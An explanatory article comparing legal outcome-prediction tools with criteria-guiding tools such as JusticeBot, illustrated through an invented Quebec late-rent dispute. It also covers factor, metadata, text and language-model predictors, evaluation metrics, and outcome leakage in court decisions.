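# Legal decision-support tools: guiding users through legal criteria or predicting case outcomes

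## From a dispute to a decision: which steps a legal tool can take over

Legal decision-support tools are computer programs that help people work out how the law applies to a particular dispute. There are two main designs. An outcome predictor predicts the court's decision from a description of the case, sometimes with a probability. A criteria-guiding tool asks the user whether the case meets each condition the law sets, supplies past cases to help the user answer, and shows what follows from the answer. The difference is easiest to see by comparing the tools with the work of a judge, which has several steps, some much easier to automate than others.

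### A late-rent dispute in Quebec

In this invented example, Anne Roy rents a Montreal flat to Marc Côté for $1,100 a month, due on the first. Côté has paid late five times in the past twelve months, by four to twelve days, but he owes nothing now. Roy's mortgage payment leaves her account on the fifth, and she has twice had to draw on a line of credit to cover it. She wants to end the lease but cannot do so alone. The termination has to come from the province's housing tribunal, according to *Termination rules*, a guide from OACIQ, the body that oversees Quebec's real estate brokers.

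In the doctoral thesis *Using Artificial Intelligence to Increase Access to Justice* (Université de Montréal, 2023), Westermann divides the process from complaint to order into five steps: finding the rule, establishing the facts, deciding whether the facts meet each legal criterion, applying the rule and determining the remedy. The judge then writes the reasons. Westermann presents this as one workable division among others, and courts differ in which step they start with.

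Finding the rule is already an obstacle for someone like Roy, who thinks of her problem as a tenant who pays late, not as an article of the Civil Code. She needs article 1971. As quoted in *JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023), it lets a landlord end the lease if the tenant is over three weeks late with the rent, or is frequently late and the landlord suffers "serious injury as a result". (Soucy's *How should we define serious prejudice in a case of frequent delays?* quotes an English text with "serious prejudice"; the French is *préjudice sérieux*.) Many people never find the rule that applies to them. Westermann cites a study by Ab Currie of people who took no action over a legal problem: almost half thought that nothing could be done, were unsure of their rights or did not know what to do. David Colarusso built a program that can help. It takes a plain-language account of a problem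 and returns the legal issues it may raise, from a list of 105.

Roy must next prove the facts behind her claim by showing that they are more probable than not (articles 2803 and 2804 of the Code). If Côté admits the late payments, the tribunal accepts them, but if he denies them, she needs bank records or witnesses. In practice, the tribunal may not ask for written evidence. For *Les expulsions pour arriérés de loyer au Québec*, Gallié, Brunet and Laniel (2016) analysed 240 decisions in which landlords had pleaded frequent lateness, and sat in on hearings at the tribunal, then called the Régie du logement. In 22 of the 25 hearings where they recorded the point, the tribunal member asked the landlord's side for nothing in writing. However, in 2012 Quebec's Superior Court held a lease termination unreasonable because the tribunal had assumed, without evidence, that late rent left the landlord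 struggling with a mortgage.

Few programs try to weigh evidence. One reason, according to Westermann, is that a written decision only summarizes the evidence, leaving out the witnesses' demeanour and the full photographs and documents. However capable the software becomes, a program that learns from decisions has no access to most of what the judge saw and heard.

### Why open-textured terms make the third step hard

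The tribunal must now compare the facts with the legal criteria, the conditions that the law sets for a result. Some criteria, such as "over three weeks late", can be checked with just a calendar. But "frequently late" is an open-textured term, which means that it has no exact definition and that applying it to new facts takes judgment.

The standard illustration comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A sign forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly covers cars, but its words do not settle whether it covers bicycles, wheelchairs or ambulances. Hart placed the car in the core of the rule and the others in its penumbra, where a judge has to draw on the rule's purpose, earlier cases and policy. He thought this looseness useful because no legislature can foresee every situation. Ronald Dworkin disagreed that judges are free to choose in such cases, and held that argument can lead to a right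 answer. The disagreement affects what a legal tool can get right. If Dworkin is correct, Roy's view that Côté is frequently late is true or false before any court rules on it. On Hart's account, a hard case has no right answer before the ruling, and the most anyone can do is estimate what the judge will choose.

Quebec's statutes define neither "frequently late" nor "serious prejudice". According to Gallié and colleagues, one or two short delays generally do not count as frequent, while three in a year can be enough, even if each lasted only days. Côté's five delays would probably qualify. For serious prejudice, the case law requires more than the ordinary inconvenience of any late payment and describes the landlord's burden as demanding. Tribunal members have nonetheless accepted as sufficient borrowing on a line of credit, time spent writing to the tenant, and even having many flats to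 manage. In one hearing the researchers watched, however, the owner took in $12,000 a month in rent against a mortgage of $6,000, and the tribunal member saw nothing serious in the delays.

That hearing was unusual, since the tribunal found serious prejudice in 222 of the 240 decisions. Judges can therefore apply a vague term quite consistently, which is a reason to try predicting outcomes. But the figure may overstate Roy's chances. Most of these landlords were also claiming rent more than three weeks overdue, whereas Côté has no arrears. The researchers had also picked half of the decisions because they dealt with a particular remedy.

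### From the criteria to an order

Applying the rule is mostly deduction. A landlord who suffers serious prejudice from frequent lateness may obtain termination, and Roy has suffered such prejudice, so he may obtain it. Programs have done this for decades. In the 1980s, Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into about 150 logical rules, which a student encoded in two months. Where the Act used a phrase such as "good character", the user had to say whether it applied.

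Even here the wording can be ambiguous. The OACIQ guide mentions rent that is three weeks late, then frequent lateness, then "causing the lessor to suffer serious injury", so a reader could think the injury condition applies to both grounds. Under Article 1971, the condition applies only to frequent lateness. Anyone who encodes a rule has to choose one reading, and Westermann cites a simple provision that had 48 possible readings.

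Choosing the remedy again requires judgment. Article 1973 lets the tribunal hold off terminating the lease and order the party in default to perform, a power central to the Cour du Québec's *Grand Maison c. Elrayes* (2025). For Côté, that would mean an order to pay on the first of each month. The Code gives no test for when to grant such an order. Among 120 decisions that dealt with these orders, Gallié and colleagues found 30 in which the tribunal made one instead of terminating the lease. In most of the 30, the tenant had paid the debt by the hearing, and the tenant was absent only in exceptional cases. Côté owes nothing, so if he attends the hearing he has a fair chance of keeping the flat, even if Roy wins on both criteria.

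She could also lose the benefit of such an order later. The Tribunal administratif du logement, as the housing tribunal is now named, publishes case summaries for parties. In one, a landlord kept accepting late rent without protest after an order to pay on the first of the month, and so waived the right to end the lease over the breach.

### Two designs, and the people who use them

The two designs differ in who performs the third step. With an outcome predictor, the machine performs it, though it may go straight from a description of the dispute to "lease terminated, 70%" without taking the steps in order. No person has to decide whether five late payments are frequent. With a criteria-guiding tool such as JusticeBot, a public tool for Quebec landlords and tenants, the user makes that decision.

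| Step | Outcome predictor | Criteria-guiding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rule | The designers choose the type of case in advance | The user picks a problem or goal; the tool leads to the rule |
| Establishing the facts | The user or a document supplies them | The user supplies them |
| Deciding whether each criterion is met | The machine, often without a separate answer for each criterion | The user, with past cases as a guide |
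| Applying the rule | The machine, as part of the forecast | The machine |
| Fixing the remedy | The machine, if the forecast extends that far | The tool shows past remedies; the user judges what to expect |

Neither design establishes the facts. Westermann points out that tools matching facts to legal concepts can show what a judge would find if the user proves those facts, a condition that lawyers understand but laypeople may miss.

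The aim of the criteria-guiding tool is called augmented intelligence, which means that the machine supplies information and structure and the person makes the judgment. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) uses the related word "augmentation" more broadly, for any software that supports lawyers or judges without replacing them. A law firm that consults an outcome predictor is augmenting its work only in this broader sense, because the assessment comes from the machine.

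The users want different things from a tool. Roy, a layperson, has to decide whether to file a claim, offer Côté a deal or drop the matter, and first she needs to learn that a rule exists and what it would require her to prove. Côté has to decide whether to attend the hearing and what to say there. A lawyer already knows the rule. Valvoda and colleagues describe the lawyer's work as turning a client's wishes into legal claims, which most often end in a settlement. The decision is therefore whether to fight or settle, and on what terms, and some firms already use forecasting software to advise clients on the risk involved. A judge has to decide the case and give reasons. Knowing how other judges usually decide may help a judge treat like cases alike, but it does not by itself justify the result.

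Courts also use software that scores how likely a person is to reoffend. Valvoda and colleagues mention a product from the company Equivant that informs parole and detention decisions. Such a score predicts a person's conduct, not a court's decision, so it belongs to a different subject.

### Where the two ideas come from

The idea of law as something to predict goes back at least to Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he wrote that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He was thinking of clients who pay lawyers to find out when the state will use its power against them. Outcome predictors try to automate much the same service.

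The other idea came from engineers and psychologists. In *As We May Think* (1945), Vannevar Bush imagined the memex, a desk-sized machine that would store a person's books and records and let its owner follow trails between them. Bush pictured a lawyer using it to keep a whole career's opinions and decisions to hand. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider proposed that people set the goals, "determine the criteria, and perform the evaluations", while machines do the routine work in between. Licklider had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs. Searching old decisions for the ones about late rent is work of that kind. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Engelbart looked for direct ways to help people understand complex situations. A shorter version,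 *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), defines augmentation to include helping the user understand the problem as well as solve it.

Licklider thought machines would probably outdo the human brain at most of its functions eventually, and he defended the partnership as the best arrangement for a long interim. On that reasoning, whether Roy should keep the third step for herself depends partly on how well machines perform it, so the answer can change. One design can also draw on both ancestries. Westermann and Benyekhlef cite Bush and Licklider as models for JusticeBot, but they also credit legal realism, the movement that took up Holmes's interest in what courts actually do.

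### Reading a performance figure

Claims about outcome predictors are usually given as scores. Readers can't tell from these scores whether the program used only information available before the decision (forecasting) or text written afterwards (outcome classification), so they have to check that separately.

A baseline is the score of a trivial rule. Suppose that 100 late-rent disputes have ended, 80 with the lease terminated and 20 with the tenant staying. A rule that always predicts termination, without analysing the case, is right in 80 of them, so a program with 75% accuracy does worse than the rule. Real baselines can be higher. Answering "yes" every time to the question of serious prejudice would have matched 222 of the 240 decisions that Gallié and colleagues analysed, or 92.5%.

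Accuracy can hide what a program does with the rarer outcome, and F1 is meant to expose that. Say the program names 25 tenants who will stay, and 10 of them do. Its precision, the share of its calls that are right, is 10 out of 25, or 0.40. Its recall, the share of the 20 staying tenants that it found, is 0.50. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.50 / 0.90 ≈ 0.44

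For the terminated leases, the same program has an F1 of about 0.84. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the outcomes, here 0.64. A rule that always predicts termination has an F1 of 0.89 for terminations and zero for tenants who stay, so its macro-F1 is 0.44. The program therefore has lower accuracy than this trivial rule (75% against 80%) but a higher macro-F1. Macro-F1 matters more if the user most needs to know about the exceptions, as Côté would.

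Calibration is how closely a program's stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If a program gives 50 disputes a 70% chance of termination and about 35 of them end that way, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 25 do, it is overconfident. A program can be well calibrated without distinguishing between cases. One that gave each of the 100 disputes, including Roy's, an 80% chance of termination would be perfectly calibrated on them.

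## How outcome predictors turn a case into a forecast

To help Anne Roy, an outcome predictor has to find differences between past disputes that were associated with different results, then check which of them appear in hers. A program that gives every late-rent dispute an 80% chance of termination doesn't help her. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) traces attempts at outcome prediction back to the 1960s. The input has changed most since then. Some programs use legal factors, some use administrative details such as the lower court and the type of party, and some use the words of legal documents. More recently, it has become possible to give a language model the facts and ask who will win.

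### From past cases to a probability

Designers of outcome predictors begin by collecting decided cases. For example, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, sampled 102,721 civil cases filed in 12 US states between 1996 and 2022. They labeled each case as a plaintiff win, plaintiff loss or settlement, and this label is the answer the program should learn to produce.

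Labels simplify outcomes by grouping different results together. In this study, a dismissal on procedural grounds counts as a plaintiff loss, just like a judgment that the claim had no merit. A designer working on late rent might choose the labels "terminated" and "not terminated". An order to pay on the first of each month and a complete defeat for the landlord would then both be labelled "not terminated", although Roy would not see them as the same result.

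The designers also turn each case into numbers. In the simplest encoding, 1 means that a feature is present and 0 that it is absent. Take an invented predictor with two features, repeated lateness and proven harm to the landlord. After training on past decisions, it uses this formula:

log-odds of termination = −1 + 1.5 × (repeated lateness) + 1 × (proven harm)

The −1, called the intercept, is the value for a dispute with neither feature. If Roy can prove the harm, her dispute has both, and its log-odds are −1 + 1.5 + 1 = 1.5. The logistic function converts this into a probability:

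probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

The weights come from training. A learning program starts with arbitrary weights, calculates a probability for each past dispute, and adjusts the weights until it has made the outcomes that occurred as probable as it can. Larger predictors have many more features and more complicated formulas, but most learn in a broadly similar way.

Without proven harm, the formula gives log-odds of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. That makes little legal sense, because a landlord who relies on frequent lateness must also show serious prejudice. Proven harm raises the landlord's chances in the formula, but nothing in the training makes it a requirement.

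Finally, the designers test the predictor on cases it did not learn from. Lera and colleagues trained theirs on the earliest 80% of their cases and tested it on the latest 20%. They removed the filing that recorded the outcome and everything else filed on or after that date. The program made a new forecast at every filing, and 61% of these forecasts were correct, compared with 45% if it had always answered "settlement".

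### Predicting from legal factors

A factor is a recurring kind of fact that tends to help or hurt one side, such as a tenant's repeated lateness. In 1974 Mackaay and Robillard encoded a type of Canadian tax case using such factors and predicted outcomes with the nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the past case most like the new one and copies its outcome. *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) describes this early example.

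Suppose four yes-or-no questions describe each late-rent dispute: whether the tenant paid late more than three times, whether the landlord had to borrow, whether the tenant still owes rent, and whether the tenant came to the hearing. Roy's answers are yes, yes, no, yes. In one earlier dispute, the answers were yes, yes, no, no, and the tenancy was terminated. In a second, they were yes, no, yes, yes, and the tenant stayed. Roy's case differs from the first dispute on one answer and from the second on two, so the rule predicts termination. This simple version counts every question equally, even though attending the hearing may matter far more than the rest.

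Lera and colleagues used a language model to summarize each filing, then converted the summaries and full texts into lists of 384 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. For each filing, they found the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar resolved cases and recorded how often the plaintiff had won. The five features that contributed most to the predictions were all win rates of this kind. The records of the judges and law firms added little by comparison.

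Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), which Kevin Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus published in 2003, adds legal structure to the comparison. They designed it for US trade secret disputes. *Issue-Based Prediction Basics*, a guide to an open-source version, explains that an expert first lists the factors and the side each one favours, then arranges the legal issues in a tree. To win, the plaintiff must show that the information was a trade secret, which requires that it was valuable and that the plaintiff kept it secret. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant misappropriated it, either by improper means or by using it in breach of a confidential relationship.

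Imagine that a manufacturer keeps the drawings of a new mixer locked away, but shows them to a possible buyer while negotiating a sale. The buyer knows that they are confidential. The talks fail, and the buyer starts to make a similar mixer. IBP would handle the manufacturer's claim as follows:

1. **Issues without factors.** No factor in the description concerns the value of the drawings or whether the buyer used them. For these issues the expert has set a default in the plaintiff's favour, and IBP applies it.
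2. **Issues where the factors agree.** The only factor on secrecy is the locked storage, which favours the manufacturer. IBP decides that issue for the manufacturer without looking at any precedent.
3. **Issues where the factors conflict.** On the confidential relationship, disclosure in negotiations favours the buyer, as *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) explains, while the buyer's knowledge that the drawings were confidential favours the manufacturer. IBP looks for past cases with the same factors. If the same side won them all, it predicts that side.
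4. **Exceptions among the past cases.** Say that plaintiffs won three of the matching cases and lost one. IBP tries to explain the loss away. Perhaps that plaintiff had also revealed the secret in a public forum, which the expert has marked as a "knock-out" factor, important enough to decide a case. The manufacturer did no such thing, so IBP sets the lost case aside and predicts a confidential relationship. If it could not explain the loss, it would decide the issue for the buyer.
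5. **The outcome.** IBP combines the answers going up the tree. The drawings were a trade secret and the buyer used them in breach of confidence, so it predicts that the manufacturer wins.

If IBP finds no matching cases at step 3, it drops the factors that favour the plaintiff one at a time and searches again. It predicts for the plaintiff only if all of these searches favour the plaintiff, and otherwise gives no answer on the issue.

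IBP is therefore not a trained statistical model like the logistic formula. *Models for Predicting Legal Outcomes* (Ashley, 2017) distinguishes machine learning from case-based reasoning, which works from individual precedents, and notes that some programs combine the two. One benefit of IBP's approach is that a lawyer can follow and dispute each step. A lawyer for the buyer could argue, for instance, that the public disclosure was not the real reason the earlier plaintiff lost.

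The guide gives IBP's accuracy as 91% on 186 published cases, and Bex and Prakken put the best result at 92%. These historical figures come from a test that predicted each case from all the others, including later ones. Ashley and Brüninghaus (2006), in *Computer Models for Legal Prediction*, thought prediction programs could guide the analysis of a new problem, but considered it risky to rely on the predictions for other purposes, such as estimating what a case is worth in a settlement.

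### Why bounded areas of law suit factors

Factor predictors work best in a bounded area of law where the same known considerations recur. The IBP guide recommends questions that courts decide often, under fairly settled law, using facts the user will know. Its example of a good question is whether someone is an employee or a subcontractor, because workers usually know who controls their hours and who owns the tools. The intent behind a murder is a poor choice because hardly anyone except the accused has the relevant information. Novel questions about blockchain contracts are also unsuitable because there are few cases to compare.

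Several well-known predictors address bounded questions. Split-Up, which Andrew Stranieri, John Zeleznikow and colleagues built in Australia in the 1990s, estimated what percentage of a couple's property each spouse would receive in a divorce. Australian law specifies what judges should consider but not how much weight to give it. The designers arranged 94 factors in a tree, with narrow ones feeding into broader ones such as each spouse's contributions and future needs. They wrote rules for some points in the tree and, where the law gave no rule, trained small neural networks on past judgments to learn how judges had weighed the factors.

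In Canada, Benjamin Alarie, Anthony Niblett and Albert Yoon used machine learning to predict whether courts would treat a worker as an employee or a contractor in tax law. Courts consider factors such as control over the work, ownership of equipment and the risk of loss. Samuel Dahan and colleagues tried to predict how many months' notice Canadian courts would award to employees dismissed without cause. Judges mainly consider the employee's age, length of service and type of job, and how easily the person could find similar work. The prediction is a number of months, so it can be close without being exact, unlike a classification as employee or contractor.

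Late rent in Quebec also looks like a bounded area, since the tribunal hears many such cases and the same kinds of facts recur. However, somebody still has to decide whether each factor is present. Medvedeva and McBride criticize a predictor for the European Court of Human Rights because its users had to answer questions that only a judge can settle with authority. Roy's 82% has the same weakness, since it holds only if the tribunal accepts her proof of harm. If she thinks the chance of that is only even, the invented formula gives her 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.62, or about 72%.

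### Predicting from details about the case and the court

Metadata describe a case's circumstances but not its merits. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) presents the best-known predictor based on metadata. The predictor forecasts whether the US Supreme Court will reverse the decision under review and how each justice will vote.

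The data came from the Supreme Court Database, in which experts have coded up to 240 variables for each case. The inputs include the types of party, the court the case came from, the legal issue (one of 384 categories), the reason for hearing the case and the month of argument. The researchers added figures on past behaviour, such as how often each justice had voted to reverse and how far the justice's political leaning was from the direction of the lower court's decision.

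The learning method is a random forest. A single decision tree applies a series of tests to a case, such as whether the petitioner is a state, and each branch ends in a prediction. One tree can easily fit chance patterns in its training data, so a random forest builds many trees, each from a different random sample of past votes and features, and averages their predictions. The program predicts the individual votes and counts them to get the outcome of the case.

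For each term from 1816 to 2015, Katz and colleagues trained their program only on earlier terms. Over the whole period, it correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of votes. A rule that picks whichever outcome was more common in the previous ten terms scored 67.5% for cases and 66.2% for votes, so the program's gain was 2.7 percentage points for cases and 5.7 for votes. The researchers had chosen the ten-term window with hindsight because it worked well, which made the rule harder for their program to beat. The program identified only half of the reversals.

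These results are now old, and even at the time the program did worse on the Court under Chief Justice Roberts than on earlier ones. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) reran the method on the term that began in October 2024. It correctly predicted 75% of the cases, or 73% when limited to information available at the oral argument, which is the same score as always answering "reverse".

Bex and Prakken object that such a program cannot justify its predictions in legal terms. A prediction may rest on the fact that the Court often reverses a particular lower court, which no lawyer could put in a brief as a reason to reverse this decision. The lack of a legal reason hardly matters to someone betting on the result or an investor with shares in one of the parties, but it matters more to a lawyer deciding which argument to make. The method is also hard to apply to other courts because few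 have a database of this quality, and nobody has coded the Quebec housing tribunal's decisions in 240 variables, for example.

### Predicting from the words of a document

Text predictors avoid most of the hand coding. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained one on decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, which rules on whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. *AI Predicts Outcomes of Human Rights Trials* (Mallinder, 2016) reported an accuracy of 79%. Guessing would have scored 50%, because the researchers used equal numbers of violations and non-violations. The study covered 584 cases, and the facts were the strongest predictor (Reeves, *Computer Predicts Trial Outcomes with 79 Percent Accuracy*).

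The program counted how often sequences of one to four words appeared in each text, and grouped words that tend to occur together into topics. A learning program then gave each sequence or topic a weight, positive if it was more common in cases with a violation and negative if it was more common in the others. To classify a new text, the program added up the weights, much as the logistic formula does for Roy, and checked whether the total was above or below a threshold.

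The program had no list of legal factors and no representation of what the words meant. It might give a phrase about prison cells a high weight because the Court had often found violations in detention cases, but it did not assess the conditions in any particular cell. Bex and Prakken conclude that predictors based on text, like those based on metadata, cannot explain their results in a legally meaningful way. The texts also came from the Court's own judgments, so the 79% figure measures how well the program classified outcomes, not how well it forecast them.

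### Asking a language model

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text to produce likely continuations, and they use context much better than word counts do. A designer can turn one into a predictor by training it further on past cases, known as fine-tuning, or by describing a case and asking for the result.

Stiglitz fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an openly available model, on US Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. Other language models extracted the relevant points from the lower court's decision, the parties' briefs and the oral argument transcript, including which justices had questioned which side critically. The fine-tuned model estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. A simulation then draws votes from these probabilities many times and counts how often the majority reverses.

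The model correctly predicted about 74% of votes and 82% of cases in the 2024 term, which it had not seen. Always predicting "reverse" would have scored 65% and 73%. The model's probabilities for votes were fairly well calibrated, with an average error of about six percentage points. These results are a clear improvement on the older methods. However, the Court decided fewer than 60 cases that term, so the nine-point gain over the simple rule in predicting cases is a difference of about five cases.

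Prompting takes much less work. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts and relevant national law from European Court of Human Rights judgments on freedom of expression. They asked it to write a legal assessment and conclude whether the state had violated the Convention. With a basic prompt, its conclusion matched the Court's in 82% of 22 cases. Always answering "violation" would have matched in 77%, one case fewer.

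The researchers also tried a prompt in which a legal expert set out the steps of the analysis. Law students rated the resulting assessments as more thorough (4.45 out of 5, compared with 3.95), but accuracy fell to 77%. There were too few cases for the drop to mean much. Still, a user who judges a forecast by the quality of its reasoning may be misled, because the more thorough analyses were not correct more often.

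In *Predicting the Court* (2026), Stillwell and Harrington had four language models from 2025 predict every case argued in the Supreme Court's 2025 term. Much of the models' accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' usual ideological positions rather than from analysis of the case. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but it shows that a language model can rely on the same patterns as a metadata predictor while writing what looks like legal analysis.

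The wording of the request also matters, because asking a model to decide a case is different from asking it how a court will decide. *Judge AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model decided cases that human judges had already decided under nearly identical conditions. The model followed precedent more closely than the judges did, much as a group of students had. Its decisions might therefore be legally sounder, but they would be poor predictions wherever judges depart from precedent. Roy should therefore ask the model what the tribunal is likely to decide.

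### What lawyers can use in 2026

Alarie, Niblett and Yoon turned their research into a company, Blue J. A tax adviser using its early product answered questions about a client's situation and received a prediction, with a probability and similar past cases. In 2023 Blue J launched a research assistant that answers tax questions in prose and cites its sources, and has since concentrated on that product.

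The large legal platforms also sell general assistants that lawyers can ask for a forecast. The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) reports a test of three of them, CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé, on *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police access to phone location data. Before the Supreme Court had ruled, the experimenters gave each assistant the main briefs and the transcript of the argument. All three predicted a reversal, two by five votes to four and the other by seven to two. They also produced draft opinions and reasons for each justice's predicted vote.

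The experimenters ran the prompt once on each platform and noted that a single case cannot establish reliability. The prompt also mixed two tasks, because the assistants had to decide the case as the justices and then predict the justices' votes. The instructions allowed only "High", "Medium" or "Low" as confidence ratings. One case cannot show how often a "High" forecast turns out to be right, which a client deciding whether to accept a settlement would need to know.

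Some predictors are available to the public. Medvedeva and McBride list a website that regularly publishes predictions for the European Court of Human Rights, and another that predicts the outcomes of Italian and Bulgarian disputes over value-added tax. Stiglitz posts forecasts of pending Supreme Court cases online, so anyone can later compare them with the results.

### The case for prediction

Supporters point out that people already forecast lawsuits and are often bad at it. Lera and colleagues cite research showing that lawyers tend to be overconfident about their own cases, and that parties who turn down a settlement offer frequently do worse at trial. Stiglitz recounts a well-known contest to predict the Supreme Court's decisions in its 2002 term. A program with six inputs correctly predicted 75% of the cases, while legal experts averaged 59%, or 66% when the researchers combined their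 votes on each case.

People have done better since. Users of a website that collects predictions from the public got 76% of the 2024 term's cases right, compared with 82% for Stiglitz's model. But they beat the model on individual votes, at about 80% to 74%, although they could read commentary and wait until just before the decision. Years earlier, when the random forest study came out, Katz told Digital Trends that the question was how best to combine expertise with statistical models.

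A forecast can also help the two sides settle. In a standard economic account, a dispute goes to trial when the plaintiff expects to win more than the defendant expects to lose, and the gap is larger than their combined trial costs. Suppose that a claim is worth $10,000 and that a trial would cost each side $1,500. The plaintiff expects a 90% chance of winning and won't accept less than $9,000 − $1,500 = $7,500. The defendant puts the chance at 50% and won't pay more than $5,000 + $1,500 = $6,500, so they go to trial. If both accept a forecast of 70%, the plaintiff will take anything above $5,500 and the defendant will pay up to $8,500, so they can settle and save the trial costs.

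The two sides may not both trust the forecast, particularly if one of them paid for it. The forecast also has to be fairly certain to be much use. When Lera and colleagues' program gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right 95 to 97% of the time, but it made such forecasts for only about one document in twenty.

The same researchers suggest that forecasts could narrow the information gap between litigants. An insurer or a landlord with hundreds of flats learns from experience how such cases end, whereas Côté has probably never seen one. A cheap and reliable predictor could give him some of that knowledge before he decides whether to attend the hearing. In an interview for Tews (2026), *Can AI Make Justice More Just?*, Alarie also talks about making the legal system more accessible. But if only the insurer or the large landlord can afford the tool, the information gap grows.

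Stiglitz argues that people can follow the law only if they can tell in advance how courts will apply it, so accurate forecasts would help them plan and avoid breaking it. Legislators could also use forecasts to see where the law is too uncertain. In the 2024 term, criminal procedure cases were hard for Stiglitz's model to predict, while disputes about judicial power were easy. But Stiglitz also warns against relying too much on forecasts, because courts often change the law in cases that the plaintiff would have been expected to lose. If a forecast persuades such plaintiffs to settle or give up, judges don't get the chance to reconsider the rule.

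Some supporters want judges to consult predictors so that like cases are treated alike. Bex and Prakken accept that judges have good reason to look at what their colleagues decide. But they think a predictor can help a judge decide an individual case only if it gives a legal justification, and that the judge should then weigh that justification rather than the prediction. Of the predictors discussed here, IBP comes closest to meeting that condition, since it shows which factors and precedents led to its answer.

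## Why many reported predictions are not forecasts

Some published outcome predictors score far higher than the ones described so far. Medvedeva and McBride mention one with 99% accuracy on decisions of French courts and another with 98% on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. These scores don't show that courts are almost perfectly predictable, because most programs of this kind read a description of the facts that the court wrote after deciding the case, and that description can reveal the result. Researchers call this problem leakage, meaning that a model's input or training data contains information that gives away the outcome and would not exist at the time of a real forecast.

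### How the result gets into the facts

If the Quebec tribunal rules for the landlord, Anne Roy, its decision might state that the tenant "paid late five times in twelve months, forcing the landlord to borrow". If it rules for the tenant, Marc Côté, the decision might state that he "was a few days late on some occasions" and that Roy "did not show more than ordinary inconvenience". Neither passage states who won, but a program trained on thousands of decisions can learn that "did not show" usually goes with a defeat for the landlord. It will then score well on other decisions written in the same way.

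Neither text exists before the hearing, so a lawyer advising Roy at that stage cannot give either one to a predictor. Roy and Côté each have their own account, and they may disagree about how often Côté paid late. Medvedeva and McBride point out that the facts often change during a case, as each side answers the other and witnesses depart from their earlier statements. The court then settles the disputes and keeps only the facts that matter under the rule it applies.

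Some leakage is easy to spot, such as a statement that a claim "succeeds" or "fails". *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) also lists less direct signs, such as a finding that a party "failed to establish" an allegation. Leakage through the choice of facts is the hardest to remove because there is no phrase to delete. If the tribunal omits Roy's line of credit because it thought the borrowing irrelevant, the omission gives information about the result.

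### Pasquale and Cashwell's objection

The best-known statement of the problem is Pasquale and Cashwell's *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism* (2018), which criticized the 79% accuracy that Aletras and colleagues had reported for predicting decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The program's input included a section on the circumstances of the case, which the Court itself had written and released with its decision. Pasquale and Cashwell compared this to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast yesterday from a nutritional analysis of what was on the judge's plate at the time.

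Aletras and colleagues anticipated this problem. They argued that the Court must summarize the facts as neutrally as possible, that it has limited powers to find facts of its own, and that the parties mostly argue about what the facts mean in law, so the summary should resemble the applications and briefs that exist before the judgment. Pasquale and Cashwell saw little reason to accept this, because almost any judge who writes up the facts already knows which legal conclusion the facts have to support, and can highlight helpful facts and leave out awkward ones. Even if the parties agree on the facts, a forecaster would have to work from the parties' own descriptions, and the study didn't test the program on those.

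They also objected to the choice of cases. The Court rejects most applications as inadmissible, largely on procedural grounds, and the study included none of these. In 2020, the Court dismissed 37,289 of the 41,700 applications it processed. Someone thinking of applying needs to know the chance of getting past that stage, which the 79% figure does not measure.

Pasquale and Cashwell also doubted that a program that counts words could add much to our understanding of law, even if it used the right documents. Their objection about the documents matters more here because it casts doubt on whether the program can forecast at all. But that objection was an argument about how judges write, and they did not measure how much the court's wording had raised the score.

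### Identifying, classifying and forecasting

Much of the confusion comes from the word "prediction". In machine learning, it covers any label a program assigns to a text, including one for something that happened years ago, while lawyers use it for future events. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) therefore separates three tasks that researchers had been grouping together.

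In outcome identification, a program finds the result stated in a judgment. In *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues (2021) wanted to know how many published Dutch eviction cases ended with the tenant having to leave. They first searched the end of each judgment for the Dutch words for "cancellation", "eviction" and "leave", and assumed an eviction if any appeared. This method was right for 86% of 912 judgments, but it fails on sentences such as "at this point, eviction is not necessary". A trained program did better, with 92% accuracy on a test set of 350. Legal researchers can use such a program to count outcomes in more judgments than they could read, but the 92% doesn't measure how well it would predict the outcome of a case that is still open.

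Outcome classification, which Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols call outcome-based judgement categorisation, is harder. Researchers remove the stated result from a judgment and have a program infer it from the remaining text, usually the facts. This can help scholars find which facts and arguments are associated with which results, but it does not help a client, because the judgment already states how the case ended.

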